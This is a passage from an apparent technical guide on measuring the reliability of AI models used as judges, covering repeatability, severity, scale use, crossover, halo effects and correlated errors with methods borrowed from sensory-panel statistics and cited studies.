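More detailed instructions often made scores more stable. GPT-4o's coefficient for the naturalness of dialogue fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with a fuller prompt, and to 0.01 when the judge also reasoned step by step. But the same changes raised Llama 4 Scout's coefficient for coherence from 0.33 to 0.53, so a developer can't assume that a longer prompt will help.

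Choi and colleagues interpret a marginal reliability below .7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to judge, but Zhu objects that marginal reliability, like an ICC, falls when the items are similar. Prompt consistency can miss a change in severity. If a typing error added exactly one point to every score, items that had shared a score would still share one, and the coefficient would be zero. The thresholds β would show the change, so they are worth reporting too.

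The method also needs more data and expertise than an ANOVA. Its main advantage is that it doesn't treat the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. For a small team with one judge and a few paraphrases, the two-way ANOVA is probably enough.

### Rating Roulette

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on the same items, with the same prompts and settings. They measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, because raw percentage agreement includes matches that occur by chance. If a model labels a random 95% of summaries "consistent" in each run, two runs will match 90.5% of the time by chance. An observed match of 90% would then give an alpha slightly below zero.

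| Judge | Is the summary factually consistent? | Which conversation is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | .33 | .27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | .63 | .51 |
| Qwen3-32B | .79 | .56 |

The judges repeated their own verdicts less often on the second task, where they compared two chatbots' conversations and could declare a tie. Even the most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the pairs.

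The judges also scored summaries from 1 to 5 on four attributes. DeepSeek and Qwen repeated their scores well for coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges had very low alphas for fluency. Repeatability therefore depended as much on the attribute as on the model. The fluency alphas may be low because most machine-written summaries are fluent. If nearly every score is a 4 or a 5, chance agreement is high, and a few changed scores can lower alpha.

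Choi and colleagues used summaries from the same benchmark and found marginal reliabilities of .81 to .92 for fluency. These results don't necessarily conflict with Haldar and Hockenmaier's, but the two studies' figures aren't interchangeable. Haldar and Hockenmaier's scores varied because the models chose words at random, whereas Choi and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0. Choi and colleagues also estimated each summary's quality from four scores together, which is more reliable than using a single score.

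Turning off sampling didn't make Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges more accurate. On the factual-consistency task, Qwen's accuracy, averaged over the two labels, was 79.4% for a typical single run, 79.2% with sampling off and 80.6% for the majority of three runs. The majority vote gained between one and three points for each of the three judges. Combining several varying verdicts can cancel out some of the mistakes that a deterministic judge would repeat on every run.

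### The Coin Flip Judge?

Yagubyan repeated each pairwise comparison 50 times and found that instability varied widely between tasks. The flip rate, or share of verdicts that differed from the most common one, averaged 13.6%, but its median was only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge's rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 tasks. The highest rate was 56%, on a reasoning task where GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict was a tie.

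To find out how many calls a stable verdict needs, Yagubyan drew random samples from the 50 verdicts and checked how often each sample's majority matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time. Samples of three matched about 90% of the time, and samples of 11 reached 95%.

The figure of 11 is an average over very different tasks. On the 14 easier tasks, three verdicts were enough for 95%. The 15 harder ones needed 15 verdicts for 90% and didn't reach 95% even with 50. This follows from simple probability. If a judge prefers story A in 60% of calls and never declares a tie, the majority of 11 calls favours A only about 75% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 65 calls. A developer could start with a few calls for every pair and add more only where the verdicts disagree. When a pair remains close, reporting the split, such as 60:40, is more informative than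 making more calls to pick a winner.

The flip rate may also include order bias. Yagubyan randomized the order of the two responses for each call, and the paper uses "A" both for the response shown first and for one particular response. If the recorded verdicts refer to particular responses, a judge that consistently chose the first one shown would flip about half the time. If they refer to positions, a judge that consistently preferred the same response would also flip about half the time.

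Flips caused by the changing order should mostly persist at temperature 0, so results there suggest how much the order matters. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8%, so random sampling probably caused most of its flips. GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, and on one task it was still 50%, which the changing order alone could produce. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to variation in OpenAI's service. Separate flip rates for each order would show whether the changing order caused them instead.

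### Newer models and creative work

Both of these studies used small or older models, and stronger ones can be much more consistent. Mehmood, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data*, tested six models on ten photographic scenes, each processed in seven ways. For every pair of versions of a scene, each model chose which had more contrast, which was more colourful and which was better overall. It judged each pair three times at a temperature of 1.

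| Judge | Contrast | Colourfulness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 6.0% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.4% | 8.9% | 7.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.5% | 2.9% | 6.4% |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 17.8% | 14.9% | 13.0% |

The percentages show how often a model's choice changed between runs. Four of the six models were less consistent about overall quality than about contrast, which gives some support for asking about defined attributes. However, consistency was a poor predictor of agreement with people. Claude's choices hardly ever changed, but the rank correlation between its ordering of the seven processing methods and that of 20 human observers was .93 for colourfulness and only .54 for contrast. Mehmood and colleagues don't report swapping the two images, so some of the consistency may come from order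 bias.

Sunkavalli's 12 essay judges were fairly repeatable too. At a temperature of 0.7, repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 43 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Nine judges reached a reliability of .80 with a single call, and the other three needed two. Sunkavalli warns that averaging more calls makes a judge's score more stable without making it more accurate.

There is much less evidence on music and fiction. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (2026) tested five open models but had each judge a clip only once under each condition, so the results can't show repeatability. For four of the five judges, though, the wording of the instruction affected scores for musical quality as much as the choice of judge did. For fiction, Haldar and Hockenmaier cite Chiang and Lee (2023), who noticed some variation in AI ratings of short stories. Yagubyan's set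 included three writing tasks, on which GPT-4o-mini's flip rates were 22%, 18% and 44%, and GPT-4.1-mini's were 0%, 40% and 0%. The two judges were least stable on different pairs, and three closely matched pairs can't establish a typical rate for stories.

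## Measuring disagreement, severity and use of the scale

J4 passed the F test for discrimination even though it ranks the four stories in the opposite order to the other judges. J3 did best on the same test, but the scores it gives are almost two points lower than J1's. A developer has to analyse all the judges' scores together to find faults like these.

### Severity, scale use and crossover

Judges differ in severity when one scores consistently lower than another, as J3 does with an average of 3.6 against J1's 5.5. They differ in scale use when one spreads the same stories over more of the scale than another. J1's averages for the four stories span six points, while J2's span only 1.5. Crossover occurs when judges rank the stories in different orders, as when J4 puts S1 first and the other judges put it last.

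*Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003) distinguishes two kinds of narrow scale use. A rater with central tendency, such as J2, rarely gives extreme scores. A rater with restriction of range also uses a narrow band, but the band can be anywhere on the scale, as when an AI judge gives nearly everything an 8 or a 9.

Severity matters if stories need a certain score to be accepted. It doesn't affect a ranking if every judge scores every story, but it does when the judges divide the work. If J2 scores S1 and J3 scores S3, S1 ranks above S3, with 5.0 against 4.5, although both judges find S3 more vivid.

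Even in a simple average, a judge whose scores are more spread out has more influence on the ranking. J1's differences between stories are four times as large as J2's, so J1 counts four times as much. A developer can correct for severity and scale use by shifting and stretching the scores, but this doesn't show which judge is right when two judges rank the stories in opposite orders.

### The two-way analysis

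A two-way ANOVA divides the variation in scores between the stories, the judges, the interaction between them, and error. The interaction is whatever remains of a judge's average for a story after allowing for the story and for the judge's severity:

interaction gap = judge's average for the story − story's average − judge's average + overall average.

S1 averages 4.0 across all four judges, J4's scores average 5.5, and the overall average is 5.1. If J4 differed from the others only in severity, it would have given S1 about 4.0 + 5.5 − 5.1 = 4.4. It gave 7.5, which is 3.1 higher.

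As in the one-way analysis, the squared gaps add up to the total. With n stories, m judges and k replicates, stories have n − 1 degrees of freedom, judges have m − 1, the interaction has (n − 1)(m − 1) and error has nm(k − 1).

| Source | Sum of squares, all four | df | Mean square | Sum of squares, without J4 | df | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 21.84 | 3 | 7.28 | 63.13 | 3 | 21.04 |
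| Judges | 23.34 | 3 | 7.78 | 21.58 | 2 | 10.79 |
| Stories × judges | 75.03 | 9 | 8.34 | 13.75 | 6 | 2.29 |
| Error | 6.50 | 16 | 0.41 | 4.50 | 12 | 0.375 |

The F for the interaction is its mean square divided by the error mean square. With all four judges, F is 8.34/0.41 = 20.5, far above the 5% critical value of 2.54, so the judges disagree about the stories by much more than the variation between replicates. Without J4, F is 6.1, still above its critical value of 3.00.

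Of the 75 points in the interaction sum of squares, J4 contributes 46, J1 16, J3 12.5 and J2 only 0.6. J2's contribution is small because J4's reversed scores cancel much of the difference between the story averages, leaving a pattern close to J2's nearly flat scores, so it isn't evidence that J2 is an ideal panelist.

Differences of both kinds are normal among trained people. López-López and colleagues found that the assessor affected the score for every attribute of their olives, and they also found many significant interactions. They regard the assessor effect as undesirable but harmless, since the ANOVA removes it. In a study of pea-protein drinks, *Using Multiple Sensory Profiling Methods to Gain Insight into Temporal Perceptions*, the assessor effect and the interaction were both significant for all 15 attributes. According to the study, such interactions are common on unmarked scales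 and hard to prevent even with extensive training. A significant interaction between AI judges is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't by itself show that any of them is unfit.

### Which divisor to use

The F for stories depends on whom the judges stand for. The three mean squares estimate

stories: V(error) + k·V(interaction) + km·V(story)

interaction: V(error) + k·V(interaction)

error: V(error).

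Suppose the four judges are a sample from a wider population that would, on average, find all the stories equally vivid, so that V(story) is zero. The stories' average scores from any four judges would still differ, because the judges' individual leanings wouldn't cancel completely. The mean square for stories would therefore be larger than the error mean square, but about the same size as the interaction mean square. Dividing by the interaction rather than the error allows for this.

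With all four judges, the F ratio for stories is 7.28/8.34 = 0.87, so there is no evidence that judges in general would find a difference in vividness. Without J4, the F ratio is 21.04/2.29 = 9.2, above the critical value of 4.76.

Dividing by the error instead gives 17.9 for the four judges, which is highly significant. This tests only whether the average of these four judges would separate the stories again if they repeated the exercise. It would, although J4 strongly disagrees with that average. The choice matters, and the 2021 edition of ISO's standard added models for treating assessors as either fixed (the only ones of interest) or random (a sample). *Rheological Properties and Sensory Profile of Yoghurt* follows the usual practice of treating products as fixed and assessors as random.

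A team that will always use the same few models as judges can treat them as fixed. If it wants to claim that one story is more vivid than another, and not just that its own judges score it higher, it should treat the judges as random. Even then, the test may find differences too easily, because the models on the market aren't a random sample and may share leanings that look like real differences between stories.

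### Separating scale use from crossover

The interaction combines scale use and crossover. J1 and J2 rank the stories identically but still produce an interaction, because J1 scores S4 six points above S1 and J2 scores it only 1.5 points above.

Brockhoff, Schlich and Skovgaard (2015), in *Taking individual scaling differences into account by analyzing profile data*, separate the two with what they call the mixed assessor model. It adds the panel's average for each product to the ANOVA and gives each assessor a slope on it:

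judge's average for a story = judge's overall average + slope × (panel's average for the story − panel's overall average) + crossover.

A slope of 1 means the judge spreads its scores for the stories as widely as the panel does on average. For J1, J2 and J3, the panel's averages are 2.83, 4.17, 5.67 and 7.17.

| Judge | Average compared with the panel's | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | +0.54 | 1.38 | −1.33 |
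| J2 | +0.79 | 0.34 | 4.04 |
| J3 | −1.33 | 1.28 | −2.71 |

For J2 and S1, the equation predicts 5.75 + 0.34 × (2.83 − 4.96) = 5.02. J2's actual average was 5.0, so almost nothing is left over as crossover. The sum of squares for scale use is

k × Σ(slope − 1)² × Σ(panel's average for the story − panel's overall average)²,

which is 2 × 0.650 × 10.52 = 13.67. The whole interaction was 13.75. The three judges therefore disagree almost entirely about how far apart the stories are and hardly at all about their order.

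The model normally tests the product differences against the remaining crossover instead of the whole interaction. Here the remainder is only 0.08 over four degrees of freedom, a mean square of 0.02. That is much smaller than the error of 0.375 because the invented scores are tidier than real ones. Dividing the product mean square by 0.02 would give an absurd F of about 1,000. Dividing it by the error gives 56, which is still much higher than 9.2 because most of the apparent disagreement came from J2's narrow use of the scale.

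ISO lists a correlation close to 1, a slope close to 1 and an intercept close to 0 as signs that an assessor agrees with the panel. The intercept is a poor measure of severity when the slope isn't 1. It is the score the line predicts for a story that the panel scores zero, and J1's is negative although J1 is more lenient than the panel. The difference between a judge's average score and the panel's is easier to interpret. The slopes are also relative, because they always average 1 when the judges make up the panel. If J2 dropped out, the slopes of J1 and J3 would both fall towards 1 even if neither judge changed its scores.

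Differences in scale use are common in human panels. Brockhoff and colleagues applied the model to 8,619 attributes from 369 sets of sensory data and found significant differences in scale use for 45.3% of them, when chance alone would have produced about 5%. With the model, differences between products were significant for 66.1% of the attributes, compared with 60.3% in the ordinary two-way analysis. The model's confidence limits were wider than the usual ones in 72.6% of cases, so it didn't make every result look more certain.

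The model treats the panel's averages as exactly known, though they are calculated from the same scores it is fitted to. *The Multiplicative Mixed Model with the mumm R package* (2018) treats this as a reasonable approximation because it still gives valid tests for differences between products. The package instead estimates the slopes and the product differences together. With AI judges, if a trained human panel has scored the test stories, its averages can replace the judges' own, and each slope then shows how the judge's use of the scale compares with the human panel's.

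A simpler method is to standardise the scores before combining them. *Flavor Profiling Using Comprehensive Mass Spectrometry Analysis of Metabolites in Tomato Soups* subtracts each assessor's average for an attribute, divides by that assessor's standard deviation, and then converts the result back to the panel's scale. This would make J1's and J2's averages identical. However, stretching J2's scores to match J1's also multiplies J2's random error by four, from 0.5 points to 2, compared with only 0.7 for J1. Standardising gives a judge that barely discriminates the same influence as one that discriminates well.

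### When one judge disagrees with the rest

The slopes need checking before anyone relies on the division between scale use and crossover, because the model can fit a reversed ranking as easily as a stretched one. J4's slope is −1.88, so J4 disagrees with the other judges about the order. With J4 included, the model still attributes 73.9 of the 75.0 points of interaction to scale use, which wrongly suggests that the judges agree on the order. A negative slope should count as crossover.

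Removing J4 would make the results look much better, raising the F for stories from 0.87 to 9.2, because J4 is the judge that disagreed with the others. That disagreement alone is not a good enough reason to remove it. A team that kept dropping the judge furthest from the average would eventually get high agreement from almost any set of judges.

J4's correlation with the average of the other three judges is −0.99, but it is also based on only four stories, and ISO advises caution with correlations on fewer than six samples. If two judges' scores are unrelated and roughly bell-shaped, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely with four stories, so about one in seven will exceed 0.7. With 24 stories, fewer than one in 10,000 would. A judge that ranked four stories at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of exactly reversing the others' order. J4's replicates are consistent enough to show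 that it isn't scoring at random, but they don't show how it would rank other stories.

The team should therefore look for a cause. J4 may have reversed the scale, especially if the prompt mentions the highest score first. It may have interpreted "vivid" as clear and direct, and so scored plain prose higher. Or J4 may be right, and the other three may be giving higher scores for something else that increases from S1 to S4, such as length.

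The reference passages can help distinguish between these explanations. A judge that scores the sentence about buying fruit higher for vividness than the one about the split fig is not applying the definition, which justifies rewriting the prompt or excluding the judge. If J4 scores the passages correctly, a person should read the stories it disagrees about before anyone removes it. Reporting the results with and without J4 lets others see how much the decision affects them.

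### The MAM-CAP table

*The MAM-CAP table* (Peltier, Brockhoff and colleagues, 2014) summarises the results of the mixed assessor model in a single table, for panels that rate many attributes. CAP stands for "control of assessor performance". The table reports tests of the panel as a whole and, where these find a problem with scale use, repeatability or crossover, shows which assessors are responsible.

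Juhász, Penksza and Sipos (2020), in *Effect of xylo‐oligosaccharides (XOS) addition on technological and sensory attributes of cookies*, used one to check 12 trained assessors, who scored seven cookies on 27 attributes from 0 to 100. These are four of the rows:

| Attribute | Mean | F-Prod | F-Scal | F-Disag | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour hue | 63.49 | 1845.01 | 0.11 | 1.36 | 2.00 |
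| Sweet taste | 78.03 | 103.97 | 1.49 | 1.36 | 2.31 |
| After-taste | 0.10 | 4.30 | 14.52 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Salt odour | 2.54 | 2.29 | 0.33 | 1.29 | 1.62 |

F-Prod tests whether the panel distinguishes the products, so it should be high. F-Scal tests for differences in scale use and F-Disag tests for crossover, so both should be low. RMSE is the square root of the MSE. The rows run from the attribute that best distinguishes the products to the one that distinguishes them worst.

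By these criteria the panel did well on sweet taste. After-taste has a significant F-Scal, but its mean is 0.10 on a 100-point scale, so almost everyone must have given almost every cookie a zero. A few scores above zero could make the F-Scal significant, so retraining the panel to use the scale would probably be a waste of time.

The high F-Prod for colour hue also needs careful interpretation, because Juhász and colleagues had the panel agree on the plain control cookie's scores in advance. Everyone gave it 10 for colour hue, while the other cookies averaged between 60 and 82. The control really was paler, but a score fixed this way has no variation and makes a panel look more precise than it is. A developer would make the same mistake by putting a story and its correct score in an AI judge's prompt and then including that story in the test.

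Another part of the table has a cell for each assessor and attribute. In *Investigating the Sensory, Nutritional, and Volatile Properties of Two Local Sweet Cherry*, a plus sign means the assessor discriminates between the samples and agrees with the panel, a minus sign means the assessor discriminates but disagrees, and an equals sign means the assessor doesn't discriminate. One assessor got a minus for bitterness. In the vividness example, J1 and J3 would get a plus, J2 an equals sign and J4 a minus. The symbols suggest different remedies, since J2 needs to use more of the scale and J4 may need a clearer definition of vividness.

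The cherry study cites Peltier and colleagues for the view that a panel stays reliable even when some members disagree, but this depends on the panel's size. One dissenter among 12 assessors changes the averages very little, whereas J4, one of four, was enough to make the differences between stories non-significant.

### Tucker-1 and eggshell plots

PanelCheck also draws two plots that show disagreement. To make a Tucker-1 plot, it arranges the scores in a grid with a row for each item and a column for each combination of assessor and attribute. It then calculates two principal components, the two sets of item values that together capture the most variation in the grid. It plots each column as a point whose coordinates are the column's correlations with the two components.

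A point's distance from the centre shows how much of an assessor's variation the components explain, and on the outer ellipse they explain all of it. If a panel is well trained, its assessors' points for an attribute should lie close together near the outer ellipse. A point near the centre belongs to an assessor whose scores are noisy or follow a pattern of their own. In Juhász and colleagues' study, the assessors' points formed tight groups near the outer ellipse for every attribute except after-taste.

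In the vividness example, J4 would be on the opposite side of the plot from the others. J1 and J2 would occupy the same point, because correlations ignore severity and spread. The plot is therefore good for finding crossover but can't show that J2 uses only a small part of the scale. It can also make judges look better than they are when the test has few items. Four items can vary in only three independent directions, so two components always explain at least two-thirds of the variation, even in random scores.

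An eggshell plot shows only the order. The items run along the horizontal axis from the lowest to the highest in the panel's consensus ranking, and each assessor's line shows a running total of the ranks that assessor gave them. For four stories, the consensus ranks of 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 1, 3, 6 and 10. J4's ranks of 4, 3, 2 and 1 add up to 4, 7, 9 and 10. Subtracting what equal ranks would give (2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10) turns the consensus line into a shallow curve, like the bottom of an egg:

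consensus: −1.5, −2, −1.5, 0

J4: 1.5, 2, 1.5, 0.

The consensus order gives the lowest possible running total, so every other line lies on or above the consensus line. The height of the gap shows how much an assessor's order differs from the consensus, and where the gap opens shows which items are ordered differently. J1, J2 and J3 would all lie on the consensus line.

Turek used both plots for the smell panel in Kraków. After the second stage of training, the assessors' points were less scattered on the Tucker-1 plot and more of their lines followed the eggshell. At both stages they had the most trouble with the weakest samples, which a single correlation for each assessor would not have shown. An eggshell plot could also show whether AI judges disagree mainly about the dullest stories or the most vivid ones.

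### Pairwise judges

Severity disappears in pairwise comparison, because a judge that finds both stories poor can still say which is better. Differences in how sharply judges distinguish the items remain. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, estimate them with BT-sigma, an extension of the Bradley–Terry model. The ordinary model gives each item a strength, s, and the chance that a judge prefers item i to item j depends on the difference between their strengths. BT-sigma divides this difference by a number for each judge, σ:

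P(judge prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j))/σ)).

If two stories differ by 1 in strength, a judge with a σ of 0.5 prefers the stronger one 88% of the time, and a judge with a σ of 2 prefers it 62% of the time. A small σ is therefore similar to a steep slope in the mixed assessor model. The method first averages the results for each pair over both orders to reduce order bias. It then estimates the strengths and σ values together from the comparisons, without human scores, and judges with a small σ have more influence on the ranking.

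Qian and colleagues tested BT-sigma with eight open models of at most nine billion parameters. The models compared 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Averaging the judges' preferences gave a rank correlation of .45 with human scores. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model raised this to .49 and BT-sigma to .50. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, also reached .50 with the ordinary model. Combining all eight judges was therefore almost no better than using the best one alone, though a developer without human scores wouldn't know for certain which judge was best.

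Judges with a smaller σ tended to agree better with people (the correlation was .72 across the eight judges). They were also much less likely to contradict themselves by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The correlation between 1/σ and avoiding such cycles was .90, so σ mostly measures how consistent a judge is with itself.

Unlike the mixed assessor model, BT-sigma doesn't separate sharpness from crossover. It fits one set of strengths for all the judges, so if most of them firmly prefer the same stories, a judge like J4 that reliably prefers the opposite ones will get a very large σ and look noisy. Qian and colleagues point out that if most judges are consistent but share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the method can't distinguish them from a majority that is right.

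The main version needs the probability a model assigns to each verdict, which many commercial services don't provide. A variant that uses only the verdicts did worse than the main version on the summaries but better on two of the four qualities in a set of chatbot replies, where the judges contradicted themselves more often.

### Severity in twelve essay judges

The most thorough study of severity in AI judges comes from educational measurement. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and methods before collecting any data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen team scored the same 977 Brazilian essays using the official rubric of Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which has five criteria worth up to 200 points each. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays, each marked independently by two trained people. The project took 110,571 model calls and cost about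 $460.

A complete grid like this is rarely possible with human examiners, who usually mark different essays. Researchers then have to separate harsh examiners from weak essays with a statistical model. Sunkavalli used one of these, many-facet Rasch measurement, in which

log(P(score s) / P(score s − 1)) = essay quality − judge severity − criterion difficulty − replicate effect − step difficulty.

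P(score s) is the probability that a judge gives score s on a criterion, and the last term is the difficulty of moving up to s from the score below. Because every judge scored every essay, the model could be checked against simple averages, which put the judges in the same order of severity.

The harshest judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 219 points below the most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, on the 1,000-point scale. On the Rasch scale the difference was 2.72. That makes the odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring scores about 15 times as good with Llama as with Claude. Here are six of the 12 judges:

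| Judge | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with the human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 |

The correlations of all 12 judges were between .47 and .56. They did not reflect the differences in severity, because subtracting 200 points from every score would leave a correlation unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation, but a student who needed a certain mark would have done much better with Llama.

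The human scores are a weak standard. They came from websites where students submit practice essays, with no record of who marked the essays, and errors in the scores lower every judge's correlation with them. The estimates that one judge is 30 points too lenient and another 189 too harsh also depend on the human scores. The 219-point spread doesn't, because it compares the judges only with each other.

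On each of the four sets of English essays, the two trained human markers' average scores differed by at most about 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will spread more widely than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was 8 to 15 times as large as the human markers'.

Severity changed with the task. Llama 3.3 70B was the only judge more lenient than the human standard in Portuguese, but in English its scores averaged 19% of the score range below those of the human markers. All 11 judges were harsher than people on every English set. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones made some judges harsher and others more lenient. Versions of the same model could also differ greatly in severity, with 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. A developer therefore can't correct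 a judge's scores by subtracting the severity measured in someone else's study.

Correcting for severity didn't demonstrably change which judge agreed best with people. Sunkavalli used half the essays to correct for each judge's severity, then ranked the judges again by their agreement with people on the other half. Some neighbouring judges changed places, but no more than chance could explain. The test could have missed small effects.

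### Where the variation came from

The two-way analysis of the Brazilian scores has an extra source of variation, because the essays answered eight different exam questions.

| Source | Share of the total variation |
|---|---|
| Exam question | 3.5% |
| Essay | 56.7% |
| Judge (severity) | 16.7% |
| Judge × exam question | 1.0% |
| Judge × essay | 14.3% |
| Replication | 7.8% |

Severity was the largest source of variance after the essays themselves. The judge-by-essay share combines scale use and crossover, and Sunkavalli didn't use a mixed assessor model to separate them. The shares depend on the sample, which was chosen to cover the whole range of human scores.

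Sunkavalli also reports each judge's dependability, φ, which has the same formula as the intraclass correlation for repeated calls. With the average figures for all the judges, φ for a single call is 56.7/(56.7 + 7.8) = .88. This covers only repeated calls to the same judge, and a developer who reports it should say so. If a different judge might do the scoring and the aim is to rank essays on one question, the judge-by-essay share also counts as error, and the figure falls to .72. If the actual marks must match, severity and the judge-by-question share count too, and it falls to .59.

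The judges also showed signs of using the scale too narrowly. Their scores averaged 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays and 216 points below them on the strongest fifth. Some of this apparent narrowing is regression to the mean. An essay may be in the top fifth partly because its human marker was generous, and a judge that doesn't share that error will score it lower even if it uses the scale perfectly.

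The English essays allowed a fairer check, because Sunkavalli could group them by one marker's scores and compare the judges with the other marker. All 11 judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets. They showed no compression on another, and on a set of long stories the typical judge stretched the scale instead. When judges do compress the scale, adding the same number of points to every score can't correct it, because weak essays need a different adjustment from strong ones.

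### Halo

A judge shows a halo effect when its general impression of an essay affects every separate score. A high correlation between the scores for grammar and argument doesn't prove a halo effect, since good writers are often good at both. Sunkavalli therefore used the Rasch model to predict each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the criterion. If the residuals (the differences between a judge's actual and predicted scores) for the five criteria still rise and fall together, the judge may be scoring its general impression.

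In the first comparison, the AI judges appeared to show a stronger halo effect than the human markers, but the two groups had scored different essays, in different languages and on different criteria. The AI judges' residuals had an average correlation of .26 on the Brazilian essays, compared with .15 for the human markers on two of the English sets. The difference just exceeded the margin of .10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance.

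Sunkavalli then had the judges score the English essays on the same criteria as the human markers and analysed both groups together. The result reversed. On one set the median judge's correlation was .19, against .36 and .47 for the two human markers. On the other it was .37, against .53 and .59. No judge had a stronger halo than the more affected marker on either set.

The second comparison is fairer but inconclusive. Sunkavalli added it only after seeing the first result, and says that a result in the other direction might not have prompted a check. The measure also depends on whose scores the model includes. The same people's correlations ranged from .00 to .26 when the model included only human markers, and from .36 to .59 when it also included the AI judges. Halo figures from different studies therefore can't be compared. To find out whether an AI judge has more of a halo than its human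 panel, a developer would have to collect scores from both on the same stories and attributes, then fit one model to all the scores.

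## Shared errors and agreement with people

Sensory assessors score in separate booths so that one person's mistake doesn't spread to the others. If one assessor rates a cookie's hardness one point too high and another rates it one point too low, the errors cancel in the average. If all the assessors rate it one point too high, they agree perfectly, but the average is still one point too high. Agreement is evidence that a score is right only to the extent that the assessors' errors are independent.

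Research on creativity relies on the same condition. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes Amabile and Pillemer's definition, under which a product is creative "to the extent that expert raters independently agree" that it is.

People's errors are only partly independent. For example, the beer panel that used its own averages as targets converged on the wrong score for maltiness. AI judges may share far more of their errors, since their training data overlaps and the judges on a panel usually get the same prompt.

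### Counting effective votes

Suppose each of k judges makes errors with variance V, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The error of their average then has a variance of

V × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

The average of n independent judges would have an error variance of V/n. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

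If the correlation r between judges' errors is 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to about two judges with independent errors, since 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9/4.52. Adding judges with the same correlation barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, or about 2.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The main tests used three sets of 1,000 language-inference items, each labelled by 100 people. In two of the sets (MNLI and SNLI), the judge decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the third (AlphaNLI), it picks the likelier of two explanations. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it differed from the most common human label, coded errors as 1 and correct answers as 0, and averaged the correlations between judges' scores over all 36 pairs. The correlation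 of 0.44 comes from a fourth test, which used RewardBench, a set of paired chatbot responses with a reference label for the better one.

| Test | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

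Even unanimous verdicts were less likely to be correct than they seemed. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all make the same mistake.

Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that groups of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on these tasks. That comparison favours people, because a mistake that most of them make becomes the correct label.

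None of these tasks involves taste. A vividness rating can be off by half a point or by four, unlike a language-inference judgment, which is either right or wrong. The formula also works for numerical errors, but the correlation may not be the same.

The number of effective votes also depends on what the panel is for. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on the same three kinds of inference task. When scored on right and wrong answers, the 32 judges were worth about two votes. When scored on how closely the share of judges choosing each label matched the share of people choosing it, the panel did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the task. The second measure is more relevant to a developer who wants to predict how widely readers' opinions of a story will vary.

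### Repeated votes from one model

Asking one model several times gives even less independent information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* sampled repeated votes at a temperature of 0.7 on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of responses designed to mislead judges. The error correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax's models. By the formula, five votes from a Qwen3 model are worth at most 1.05 independent votes, and five from a MiniMax model about 1.3 or 1.4.

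The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. These figures are weak evidence that correlation cancels the benefit of voting, because the model was right less than half the time and five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 0.43. The results across all the single-model panels are more convincing. Predictions that assumed independent votes typically missed a panel's actual accuracy on LLMBar by 7.8 percentage points, while predictions that allowed for correlation missed by 0.8.

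A judge that gives the same verdict every time also repeats its mistakes, so good repeatability leads to a high error correlation between repeated votes.

### The case for mixed panels

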